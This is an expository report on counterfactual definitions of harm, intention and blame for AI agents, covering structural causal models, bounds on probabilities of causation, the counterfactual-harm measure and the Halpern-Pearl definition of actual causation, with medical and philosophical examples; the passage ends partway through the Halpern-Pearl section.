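# Counterfactual definitions of harm, intention and blame for AI agents when experiments do not fix the causal model

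## Structural causal models and what interventions leave open

Counterfactual definitions of harm, intention and blame compare what happened with what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. If an AI system in a hospital chooses a treatment for a patient and he dies, his family may ask whether he would have lived without it. A clinical trial can provide survival rates with and without the treatment, but those rates describe groups, and the family is asking about one patient. In many formal accounts, whether the system harmed him and how much blame it bears depend on the answer.

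The usual way to compute such an answer is with a structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the 1990s on. A fully specified model always yields an answer, but many different models predict the same result for every experiment on the variables in question and still yield different answers for the family.

### From the model to the counterfactual

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as having four parts: observed variables; unobserved background variables, or noise; an equation that determines each observed variable from its direct causes and its noise; and a probability distribution over the noise. In the hospital, the observed variables might be the action X (1 if the system gives the treatment, 0 if it withholds it) and the outcome Y (1 if the patient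 survives, 0 if he dies). The noise covers everything else that affects survival but is not recorded, such as an unnoticed infection.

A context, or setting, assigns a value to every noise variable. The equations are deterministic, so as long as they contain no feedback loops, the context fixes everything that happens in a single case and everything that would happen under other actions. With feedback loops, the equations may have several solutions or none, as Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) point out in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*.

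An intervention, written do(X=x), sets the variable X to x by outside action. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations and the noise unchanged. Yₓ is the value that Y then takes. Each context therefore determines two outcomes for the patient, Y₀ without the treatment and Y₁ with it, but only one of them occurs. A counterfactual is a claim about the outcome that does not occur.

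Computing a counterfactual takes three steps. First, we infer the noise by discarding the contexts that conflict with what happened and reweighting the rest. Second, we replace the action's equation with X=x. Third, we recompute the outcome from the altered equations and the inferred noise.

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of an imaginary population in which a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient and kills every other one. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Resistance is rarer among patients who went untreated and died than in the whole population, partly because the physicians gave the drug mostly to resistant patients and partly because resistant patients are more likely to survive without it. In the first step, we calculate that about 2% of these untreated patients who died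 were resistant. In the second, we suppose that all of them received the drug. In the third, we find that only the resistant ones would have survived, so treatment would have saved about 2% of the group.

The same population shows why passive records are a poor guide to the effects of interventions. In the records, 74% of treated patients and 32% of untreated patients survive, which makes the drug look excellent. But a randomised trial would find 25% survival with the drug and 40% without it. The records are misleading because the physicians knew which patients to treat. Most people who have taken a statistics course know that correlation does not establish causation, but fewer know that experiments can also fail to settle counterfactuals. A pair of coins is enough to show this.

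### Two models that no experiment tells apart

Let E be a fair coin that nobody sees. A second fair coin, independent of the first, determines the action X. In Model A, the outcome is Y=E whatever the action. In Model B, Y=E if X=0 and Y=1−E if X=1, so changing the action always reverses the outcome.

| Coin E | Model A: Y₀ | Model A: Y₁ | Model B: Y₀ | Model B: Y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
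| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every column holds one 0 and one 1, and each row has probability one half. So in both models, half the patients survive under do(X=0) and half survive under do(X=1). If Y is set instead, X is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both models. With no intervention, each of the four combinations of X and Y has probability one quarter in both models. Models A and B are therefore interventionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same probabilities under every intervention on the observed variables, and a larger trial would only confirm the match more precisely.

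The two models differ along the rows. In Model A, Y₀ and Y₁ agree in both contexts, so a different action would never have changed the outcome. In Model B, they disagree in both contexts, so a different action would always have changed it.

Suppose a patient received the treatment and died (X=1, Y=0). In Model A, his death implies E=0. Changing the action to X=0 and recomputing still gives Y=0, so he would have died without the treatment too. In Model B, where the treatment reverses the coin's effect, his death implies E=1. Changing the action to X=0 now gives Y=1, so he would have lived. Bareinboim and colleagues use nearly the same pair of models, a variation on a construction of Pearl's, and conclude that the two models imply opposite accounts of who or what is to blame for such a death.

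### The coupling

The coin example illustrates a general limit of experiments. Treating a patient reveals his Y₁ and hides his Y₀, and withholding treatment does the reverse. A trial can therefore be used to estimate the distribution of Y₁ from the treated group and the distribution of Y₀ from the untreated group, but it never shows both outcomes for the same patient. Models A and B differ in the joint distribution of Y₀ and Y₁, called the coupling, which the trial cannot determine however many patients enrol. This report uses "structural underdetermination" to mean that interventionally equivalent models can imply different counterfactuals.

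When the action and outcome each take two values and the action is chosen independently of the noise, one can list all the couplings. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, sort the contexts into four types. In hospital terms, some patients die whatever the system does, some survive whatever it does, some survive only with the treatment, and some survive only without it. The experimental results determine the shares of these four types except for one free number, λ, which can be taken to be the share who die whatever the system does. With the coins' probabilities, λ can lie anywhere from 0 to ½. The action makes a difference to no patients in Model A, where λ=½, and to all of them in Model B, where λ=0. At λ=¼, it makes a difference to half the patients.

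Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the coins are a typical case. They arrange causal questions in three layers: associations (what goes with what in passive data), interventions (what happens if one acts), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a case, given what did). Relative to a given model, a layer collapses into a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that the models for which collapse happens form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. To prove that interventional probabilities do not determine counterfactual ones, they take two contexts in which some outcome under an intervention differs, and swap the two values with a small probability. Done properly, the swap changes a joint counterfactual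 probability but no interventional one. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, use topology to reach a parallel result, that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, the topological term for a negligible set.

Two limits on the theorem matter for AI agents. First, it shows that some counterfactual question stays open in almost every model, but a particular question, perhaps the one a court cares about, may still have a settled answer. Second, the theorem allows exceptions in a measure-zero set of models, and a program with hard-wired rules may well belong to that set, since engineers do not draw software at random from a smooth distribution.

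Dawid (2000) had gone further long before the theorem, arguing in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* that counterfactuals are unnecessary and potentially misleading for inferring the likely effects of applied causes. He objected that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or test the assumptions people make about them, even though conclusions may be sensitive to those assumptions. Dawid (2014) prefers a small extension of ordinary statistics that uses neither potential responses nor deterministic equations. In *Causal Structure Learning*, Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen (2017) agree that such assumptions are untestable. The noise values under different interventions are never observed together, so any claim about their joint distribution is unfalsifiable in principle. The paper's methods for learning causal graphs don't require such a claim.

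Dawid's argument is strong as a claim about forecasting and choosing treatments. It bears less directly on the family's question, which concerns a single past death and depends on what would have happened otherwise. One response is to conclude that the question has no scientific answer. Another, which De Lara (2025) takes in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, is to keep the question and be open about what the answer rests on. He grants that the coupling is an arbitrary and untestable choice, but notes that concepts such as harm and individual fairness depend on it. He proposes a format in which the analyst estimates the interventional part from data, then chooses the coupling separately and explicitly.

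De Lara wants a new format because ordinary structural equations hide the choice. In his example, a randomised trial measures health after doses between 0 and 10. At each dose, health follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 around an average that peaks at dose 7. Alice took dose 4 and scored 5, well below that dose's average of about 7.8. The trial does not settle how she would have scored on dose 6, where the average is about 9.7. The textbook equation adds a patient's noise to the average for the dose, which assumes that patients keep their rank. Someone unusually ill on one dose would be equally ill relative to the average on the other, so Alice would have scored about 6.9. De Lara's second equation flips the sign of the noise for doses above 5. It fits the trial exactly as well but reverses the ranks, so Alice would have scored about 12.6. A third model links the two scores more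 loosely, so that neither determines the other. An analyst who chooses the first equation because it is the simplest assumes, without noticing, that patients keep their rank, and this assumption determines the answer about Alice.

### How far experiments narrow the answer

The coupling can vary only within limits, which simple algebra gives. Let q be P(Y₀=1, Y₁=0), the share of patients whom the treatment kills, meaning they would survive untreated but die if treated. Let p₀ = P(Y₀=1) and p₁ = P(Y₁=1) be the survival rates that a trial measures. The other three shares follow by subtraction.

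| | Dies if treated | Survives if treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survives untreated | q | p₀ − q |
| Dies untreated | 1 − p₁ − q | p₁ − p₀ + q |

No share can be negative. The four entries therefore require q ≥ 0, q ≤ p₀, q ≤ 1 − p₁ and q ≥ p₀ − p₁, which together say:

max(0, P(Y₀=1) − P(Y₁=1)) ≤ P(Y₀=1, Y₁=0) ≤ min(P(Y₀=1), P(Y₁=0)).

Any q in this range gives valid probabilities for the table, and a noise variable with one value for each of the four cells turns the table into a structural causal model. So the trial alone cannot narrow the range further. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use linear programming to obtain the same interval, with the two actions exchanged.

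For the coins, the interval runs from 0 (Model A) to ½ (Model B). If instead 90% survive untreated and 30% survive treated, q lies between 60% and 70%. The width of the interval always equals the smallest of p₀, 1−p₀, p₁ and 1−p₁, which is the probability of the rarest result under either action. The interval is therefore widest when the outcomes of both actions are close to a toss-up, and it narrows as either action's outcome becomes predictable.

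The family is asking about a patient who received the treatment and died, so the probability they need conditions on more than q does. This is the probability of necessity, the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred. Here it is P(Y₀=1 | X=1, Y=0). If the action is independent of the noise, as in a trial, it equals q divided by P(Y₁=0). In the coin example it can be anything from 0 to 1, so the trial doesn't narrow the answer to the family's question. With survival rates of 90% without treatment and 30% with it, the probability of necessity is at least 0.6/0.7, about 86%, and it becomes fair to say that the treatment very probably killed the patient.

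Tian and Pearl connect this lower limit to a legal rule of thumb. Courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. Where nothing confounds exposure and harm, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the ratio of the risk with exposure to the risk without it. A more than doubled risk therefore guarantees that the harm was more probably than not due to the exposure. The rule errs on the side of the defendant, because a ratio below two does not settle whether the harm was more probably than not due to the exposure. In Model B the ratio is exactly one, although the treatment caused every death among the treated.

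An AI system that reads a patient's chart before it acts does not choose independently of the noise, and this can help narrow the limits on counterfactual probabilities. Tian and Pearl show that combining a trial with records of what happened under the agent's own choices gives tighter limits than either source alone. In the resistance example, the trial finds that 25% of the population would survive with the drug. The records show that patients who received the drug and survived make up 21.5% of the population, so untreated patients who would have survived with it make up the other 3.5%. Untreated patients who died make up 48.3% of the population, so the drug would have saved at most 3.5/48.3 of them, or about 7%. The full model gave 2%, while the data are consistent with anything from 0 to 7%, which is precise enough for many purposes.

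More complicated cases need a computer. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, search all models that share a given causal diagram (a graph of which variables act on which) and reproduce the data, and report the smallest and largest values of the counterfactual probability among them. They prove that the search only needs to cover models whose noise takes finitely many values. The exact calculation can still take exponentially long, so they approximate it by random sampling. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives explicit formulas for actions and outcomes with more than two values, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the limits using whatever parts of the diagram an analyst knows.

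### When the answer is settled all the same

A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model consistent with the stated data and assumptions. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) uses a definition of this kind. It also uses the standard way to prove that a quantity is not identifiable, which is to exhibit two models that agree on the data but differ on the quantity. Models A and B do this for the probability of necessity. Experiments do settle many counterfactuals when the causal diagram is given, and the paper provides a complete procedure for finding them.

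Some counterfactual questions concern groups. When the action has two values, the survival rate that untreated patients would have had if treated can always be identified from a trial and the records. In the resistance example, 71% of the population went untreated, and the rate is 3.5/71, or about 5%. Identification can fail when the group is narrowed to untreated patients who died, because the action may affect the outcome that defines the group.

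Experiments also determine the counterfactuals when the mechanisms are deterministic. Bareinboim and colleagues observe that if Y copies X, any model that matches the experiments must have Y copy X in every context with positive probability, which fixes every counterfactual. Many actions of software agents work this way. If a file disappears if and only if the agent runs the delete command, a deleted file would still exist had the agent not run it. Counterfactual probabilities are identifiable even when only one of the two actions has a certain outcome. If the treatment kills everyone who receives it, the interval for q shrinks to a point, and the dead patient's probability of necessity equals the untreated survival rate. That rate may be 50%, which would leave the family as unsure as before whether the patient would have survived without treatment.

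Variables that the action cannot affect keep their actual values in the counterfactual. The patient's age and last year's scan would have been the same if the system had withheld the treatment. Shpitser and Pearl's procedure merges the actual and counterfactual copies of each such variable into one.

Otherwise one must add assumptions. The most common is monotonicity, which means that the action can push the outcome in only one direction. If the treatment never saves anyone who would have died without it, the bottom right cell of the table is zero, q equals p₀ − p₁ exactly, and the lower limits above become the answers. If instead it never kills anyone who would have lived without it, q is zero and the system has caused no deaths. Data can refute monotonicity but cannot establish it. A trial in which survival falls under treatment rules out the second version, and Tian and Pearl derive further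 inequalities that the trial and the records must jointly satisfy. The coins pass every such check in both directions, so assuming monotonicity there amounts to choosing Model A. The assumption has to come from knowledge of the mechanism, which may not exist for a drug with known side effects or an agent acting among people who react to it.

Measuring more variables can also help distinguish between models. Models A and B are equivalent relative to the variables X and Y, but anyone who found a way to read the coin E could hold it at 1, vary the action, and see which model is true. Gresele and colleagues show that even data that fall short of this can help. They take one study of a treatment and a separate study of a rare condition that affects recovery from the same disease, with no patient in both. A single model has to account for both studies, which can rule out some couplings that each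 study alone would permit. So "untestable" in Dawid's sense means untestable with a given list of variables, which researchers may be able to extend.

### A test for definitions

This suggests a way to examine any definition that judges an agent's conduct. We vary the coupling, while holding fixed every interventional probability and what was observed in the case, and see whether the verdict changes.

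One possible verdict on the hospital's system, "The treatment lowered the patient's chance of survival", is false in both Model A and Model B, because its truth depends only on p₀ and p₁. Another, "The treatment killed him", is false in Model A but true in Model B. Anyone who asserts or denies this second verdict based on a trial with the same results as the coins is assuming a coupling that the trial did not establish.

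Comparing a definition's verdicts on models A and B is a quick first test of whether it is exposed to structural underdetermination. Different verdicts prove that it is, but if the verdicts match, they could still differ for another pair of models. Ruling out underdetermination therefore requires a general argument, for instance that the definition uses only interventional probabilities or that the case meets one of the conditions for identifiability. A measure of harm that compares the patient's outcome with his outcome under a default action depends directly on the coupling, whereas the Halpern-Pearl definition of actual causation works inside a single context and also depends on how the modeller writes the equations. When the noise is an AI agent's own random draws, a sampling scheme such as Gumbel-max determines the coupling, and the test is then whether the verdict changes with the choice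 of scheme.

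## Counterfactual harm measured against a default action

The counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, holds that an event harms a person if she would have been better off had it not occurred, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) puts this in terms of possible worlds. An event is harmful overall if and only if the person is better off in the closest possible world without it than she is as a result of it. The abstract of Adam Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026) describes counterfactual accounts as still dominant, although the paper raises a new objection to them.

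In a structural causal model, the closest possible world is the same context under a different action.

### From the account to a formula

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use such models to turn the account into a number. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, which may be doing nothing but need not be. Call the default action 0, so that Y₀ is the outcome it would have led to, and let U(x, y) be the utility of the affected person when action x leads to outcome y. If the agent took action x and outcome y followed, the harm is

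h(x, y) = Σ P(Y₀=y′ | X=x, Y=y) × max(0, U(0, y′) − U(x, y)),

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action could have had. For each y′, we work out how much better off the person would have been, count zero if she would have been no better off, and weight the result by the probability of y′ given what happened. The benefit b(x, y) uses the same formula with the subtraction reversed. The original formula also conditions on recorded facts that the action cannot affect, such as the patient's medical history.

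Suppose survival has utility 1, death has utility 0, and the default is no treatment. A patient who survives has suffered no harm. For a patient who received the treatment and died, the harm is the probability that they would have survived without it, P(Y₀=1 | X=1, Y=0). This is the probability of necessity, so answering the family's question about one death also measures how much harm the system did.

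An agent that is still deciding needs the expected harm, which is the average of h(x, y) over the possible outcomes y of action x. When survival is the only outcome and there is no confounding, the expected harm is q, the share of patients whom the treatment kills. A trial gives only an interval for q.

Richens and colleagues prove that expected harm and expected benefit together account for the whole change in expected utility:

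E[U | x] − E[U | 0] = E[b | x] − E[h | x].

For any pair of outcomes y and y′, either the gain or the loss is zero, and the gain minus the loss is U(x, y) − U(0, y′). The average of this difference is the average utility under x minus the average utility under the default, and neither average depends on the coupling. A trial can therefore show how far expected benefit exceeds expected harm without determining the size of either. Any change of coupling that adds 0.1 to the expected harm also adds 0.1 to the expected benefit.

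An agent maximising expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for an equal amount of extra benefit. To prevent this, Richens and colleagues replace the utility U with the harm-penalised utility V = U − λh, where h is the harm and λ is the agent's harm aversion. If λ is 0, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. If λ is 1, it accepts one more unit of expected harm only for at least two more units of expected benefit. The penalty makes the decision depend on the coupling again. Richens and colleagues accept this drawback and also prove that no objective based only on actual outcomes avoids needless harm in every environment.

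They illustrate the rule with an AI assistant that manages an investment for a user called Alice. Her return is uncertain, with a mean and standard deviation of $100 each. The assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and hand back $80. An agent that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. An agent that penalises variance either enlarges the investment or cancels it, and never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. With the untouched investment as the default, a harm-averse agent makes the trade once λ exceeds about 12.

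The coupling in this example is known because each action scales, shifts or cancels the same market return. As long as Alice's investment is too small to move prices, anyone can look up afterwards what she would have earned under a different action. In medicine, it is seldom possible to find out how a patient would have fared under a different treatment.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

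The main example in *Counterfactual harm* is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive under either treatment. Richens and colleagues observe that doctors nevertheless favour treatment 1, because nobody who dies after receiving it would have lived without it.

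Their structural causal model has three independent noise variables:

- Half of the patients are robust, meaning that they recover if untreated.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1. Patients who receive treatment 1 survive if they are robust or not resistant.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients who receive treatment 2 survive if and only if they are not allergic.

Treatment 1 would do harm only if a robust patient died after receiving it, which the equations rule out, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 harms patients who are both robust and allergic, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Both treatments raise survival by 0.3, so by the theorem their expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4.

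The harm-penalised utility is then 0.8 for treatment 1, 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2 and 0.5 for no treatment. Treatment 1 has the highest utility for any positive λ. If only treatment 2 is available, an agent with λ above 3 prefers to leave the patient untreated.

To test the definition for structural underdetermination, we keep the survival rates and vary the coupling. The interval for q runs from max(0, 0.5 − 0.8) = 0 to min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2. It is the same for both treatments, since their survival rates are the same. Three of the possible couplings look like this:

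| Share of patients | Harm 0 | Harm 0.1 | Harm 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive only if treated | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Survive only if untreated | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Survive either way | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Die either way | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

In every column, 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive treated. A trial that records only survival therefore cannot show which column describes which treatment, and treatment 2 could be the harmless one. The harm in a single case is even more uncertain. If a patient dies after receiving treatment 2, the harm is 0.5 in the model above, but the survival rates are consistent with any value from 0 to 1.

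The treatments differ in harm because of how the example is worded. "Does nothing" means that 40% of patients would have had the same outcome without treatment 1, which is a claim about the coupling and sets the harm at exactly 0. "Kills" is less definite. If a treatment kills only those who would otherwise have lived, killing 20% of patients is a harm of 0.2. Richens and colleagues get 0.1 because in their model the allergy is independent of robustness, so half of the patients who die of it would have died of the disease anyway. If every allergic patient were robust, the harm would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be 0.

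Better measurements could determine the harm. Suppose doctors could test for the allergy before the trial. If all allergic patients died on treatment 2 and all the others lived, the treatment's harm would be 0.2 times the survival rate of untreated allergic patients, a rate the trial would measure. A test that identified the robust patients would determine the harm of both treatments, because each patient's untreated outcome would then be certain.

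Without such tests, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit on harm in the harm-penalised utility. The upper limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so an agent that followed this advice would be indifferent between them, as would an agent that ignored harm. It would also need a λ of only 1.5, rather than 3, to prefer no treatment to treatment 2.

Peet and Pitcovski (2022) raise a similar difficulty without the statistics in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*. They argue that if physical processes are chancy, as our best theories suggest, then the comparative account combined with the standard approach to counterfactuals makes the value of any event extremely indeterminate, from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They avoid this with a theory of counterfactuals that allows us to ignore atypical scenarios. That theory would not help with the two treatments, because none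 of the columns in the table describes an atypical scenario.

### A dose study and its hidden coupling

Richens and colleagues also apply their method to real data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The data come from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which pooled five randomised trials in schizoaffective patients. The outcome is improvement on the PANSS symptom scale. Average improvement relative to placebo rises with the dose, peaks at 10.4 points at about 19.3 mg a day, and then declines slightly.

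The model is

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε,

where a is the dose, f is a fixed function that bends the curve, and ε is noise. Richens and colleagues draw θ₁ and θ₂ from normal distributions, take the improvement as the utility, and use a dose of zero as the default. With λ=0, the best dose is the one with the greatest average effect, 19.3 mg. With λ=100, it falls to 17.3 mg. They report that a dose somewhat below 19.3 mg can cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the effect, and that a cut of 50% costs only 0.2%.

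These figures depend on how each patient's outcomes at different doses are coupled. Richens and colleagues keep θ₁, θ₂ and ε the same when they change the dose to compute a counterfactual, so each patient has one curve and one noise value for all doses. The noise cancels out of the comparison, and the drug harms only patients whose own curve is below zero at the dose they take.

Such patients are very rare in the model. At 19.3 mg, the curves have a mean of 10.4 points and a standard deviation of about 4. With these numbers, the paper's formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points, compared with an average benefit of about 10. The 90% reduction applies to this tiny amount, and λ has to be as large as 100 to move the dose by 2 mg.

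It's also doubtful that the curves describe individual patients. The variances of θ₁ and θ₂ (0.03 and 0.10) measure Crippa and Orsini's uncertainty about the average curve, and they use them to draw its confidence interval. Pooling more trials would shrink these variances even if patients differed as much as before. Richens and colleagues also assume for simplicity that θ₁ and θ₂ are independent, but Crippa and Orsini report a covariance of −0.05. Including it more than halves the standard deviation at 19.3 mg and makes the expected harm practically zero.

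The patients in the trials varied much more than this. Within the groups that received the same dose, the standard deviation of the improvement was between 18 and 29 points. Suppose it is 20 points both with and without the drug, that both distributions are bell curves, and that the averages differ by 10.4 points. The expected harm then depends almost entirely on how the two outcomes of the same patient go together:

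| Relation between a patient's two outcomes | Expected harm (points) |
|---|---|
| Patients keep their rank | 0 |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Independent | 7 |
| Ranks reverse | 11 |

All four rows predict the same trial results. Some of the variation is measurement error, which harms nobody, so the true upper limit is lower than 11. There is also no reason to expect a drug to reverse the ranks. But even a correlation of 0.8, a strong link between the two outcomes, implies nearly 300 times as much harm as the model in the dose study does.

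If the spread of outcomes differs between the drug and placebo groups, the drug cannot have had the same effect on everyone. If the spread is the same, the effect may still have varied, because *Understanding variability* (Howes and Chapman, 2024) points out that opposite effects in different patients can cancel out. In one of the five aripiprazole trials, the standard deviation was 18.3 points at every dose, including zero. This would happen if the drug improved every patient's score by the same amount, but it is also compatible with every row of the table.

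Howes and Chapman describe a case in which changing an assumption of this kind reversed a published result. A meta-analysis of antipsychotic trials found that response varied less among patients on the drugs than among those on placebo, but a reanalysis of the same 17,202 patients found that it varied more. The first analysis assumed that the effects of treatment and placebo were positively correlated, while the second, using patient-level and study-level data, took it to be negative.

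The trials do support the average curve, although newer evidence has shifted it. Furukawa, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, pooled 12 aripiprazole studies and found that the effect levels off between 8 and 12 mg a day, reaching 95% of its maximum at 10.2 mg. Under other modelling choices, it levelled off at doses ranging from 10 to 20 mg. If the main estimate is right, doctors can justify a dose well below 19.3 mg without calculating counterfactual harm, because the loss of effect is small and higher doses have known side effects.

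### Choosing the default action

A long-standing objection to the comparative account is that it counts failing to benefit someone as harming them. In a standard example, Alice considers giving her friend Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Alice harmed him, which seems wrong.

Richens and colleagues answer that the comparison needs a suitable default. Alice owes Bob nothing, so the default is that she keeps the clubs. She does keep them, so her action matches the default and does no harm. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands the clubs over. Withholding them then does one unit of harm, if the clubs are worth one unit of utility. Both versions have the same causal model, in which Bob has the clubs if and only if Alice gives them to him, so there is no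 uncertainty about what would have happened had she acted differently.

In the medical example, the harm also depends on the default. Suppose a patient goes untreated and dies. If a passing bystander failed to treat him, the natural default is no treatment and the harm is 0. If it was a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1, the default is treatment 1, and in the model above the patient would have survived with probability 0.6.

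Varying the default and the coupling separately shows how much each affects the measured harm. The values in the table hold if the action was chosen independently of the patient's noise, as in a randomized trial.

| What happened | Default action | Harm in the model | Harm the survival rates allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment, patient died | No treatment | 0 | 0 |
| No treatment, patient died | Treatment 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 |
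| Treatment 2, patient died | No treatment | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Treatment 2, patient died | Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 to 1 |
| Treatment 2, patient died | Treatment 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the default matters most. The doctor did harm of at least 0.6 whichever coupling is true, and the bystander did none. A lawyer could establish that difference from the survival rates and the doctor's duties. In the third and fourth rows, the harm is completely undetermined even if people agree on the default.

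Disagreements about the default action and about the coupling call for different remedies. People who disagree about the default may agree on every counterfactual and differ only about which one to use, and a contract, a clinical guideline or a court can settle that by specifying the default. People who disagree about the coupling differ about what would have happened to the patient. A hospital can't settle that by decision, but it can gather more informative data or adopt an assumption and say so.

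Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They regard the choice as part of the question, just as a claim that a drug is effective leaves open what the drug is being compared with. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes a more principled answer. On this account, each situation raises its own question about the person's interests, and only some alternative actions are relevant to that question. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of utility instead of a default action, and they too find that reasonable people can disagree about the default and therefore about the harm.

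An AI agent's designers have to choose a default action before the agent can compute harm. For systems that choose a series of treatments, Richens and colleagues propose taking the default at each step from the standard treatment rules. Harm then means doing worse for a patient than standard care would have done. If standard care is poor, a system can score well by this measure and still leave patients worse off than if nobody had treated them.

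### Preemption and causal paths

Another old objection to the comparative account involves two thieves. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so on the comparative account Alice did him no harm. The problem arises under the obvious default, in which Alice leaves the clubs alone, so choosing a different default does not help.

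Richens and colleagues respond with a path-specific version of harm. They switch Alice's action to the default but let the change affect Bob only along selected causal paths. Here they block the path through Eve, so she does nothing, as in the actual case. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's direct harm is 1, while her total harm, with all paths open, is 0.

The analyst must decide which causal paths to block, and the causal model may not help. Suppose Bob has $2, and Alice steals $1, which stops Eve from stealing both. The direct harm is 1 and the total harm is 0, and most people would say that Alice harmed him. In a second story, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice cannot rescue him, so she shoots him to give him a painless death. If we score survival as 2, a painless death as 1 and death by torture as 0, the equations and numbers are the same as before, yet many people would say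 that Alice did not harm him. Richens and colleagues conclude that direct and total harm are different quantities, and that whether Alice harmed Bob is ambiguous until someone specifies which is meant.

The choice of paths can also change which counterfactuals the analyst needs to know. Suppose that, in the original story, Eve would have stolen the clubs with 70% probability if Alice had held back. The total harm is then 0.3, and to compute it the analyst must know how Eve would have behaved. The direct harm is still 1, and to compute it the analyst only needs to observe that Eve did nothing.

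## Actual causation and its dependence on equations and context

If Alice hadn't stolen Bob's golf clubs, Eve would have. Richens and colleagues could count Alice's theft as harmful only by choosing a causal path to block. Older work starts with the separate question of whether the theft caused the loss, a relation philosophers call actual causation. It holds between particular events, so "the faulty brakes caused yesterday's crash" is a claim about actual causation, while "smoking causes cancer" is a general causal claim.

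### Where the but-for test fails

The law's usual test for causation is the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, shows the test's main weakness with a well-known case. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the test because the bottle would have broken without it, yet we want to say that her throw broke the bottle and Billy's didn't. This is called late preemption, in which one event brings about the outcome before a backup that is already under way can do so.

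The test also fails under overdetermination, when two events contribute to an outcome and either alone would have produced it. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and each would have burned the forest down by itself. Neither is a but-for cause, so by this test the fire has no cause.

### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 to deal with such cases and revised it in 2005. Halpern's version of 2015, known as the modified definition, is simpler and stricter than both. It applies to a particular model and a particular context. There, X=x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

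- **AC1.** X=x and φ both occur.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that φ would not occur if we set X to some other value x′ and held the variables in W at their actual values.
- **AC3.** X=x contains nothing superfluous. If it combines several events, no smaller combination of them satisfies AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. By holding the variables in W fixed, AC2 can also identify causes that the but-for test misses.

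*A Causal Analysis of Harm* restates the definition in terms of contrasts. X=x rather than X=x′ is a cause of φ rather than φ′ if setting X to x′, with W held at its actual values, brings about φ′, an outcome incompatible with φ. The contrast matters when an agent has more than two options. Suppose a patient in the two-treatments case would die untreated and would survive on treatment 1, but is allergic to treatment 2 and dies when an AI system gives it to him. In a model that includes only the treatment and the outcome, giving treatment 2 rather than treatment 1 caused him to die rather than survive, but giving treatment 2 rather than nothing did not, because he would have died anyway.

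To apply the definition to the bottle, Halpern uses five variables. ST and BT are 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH are 1 if their stones hit the intact bottle, and BS is 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are:

- SH = 1 if ST = 1.
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0.
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1.

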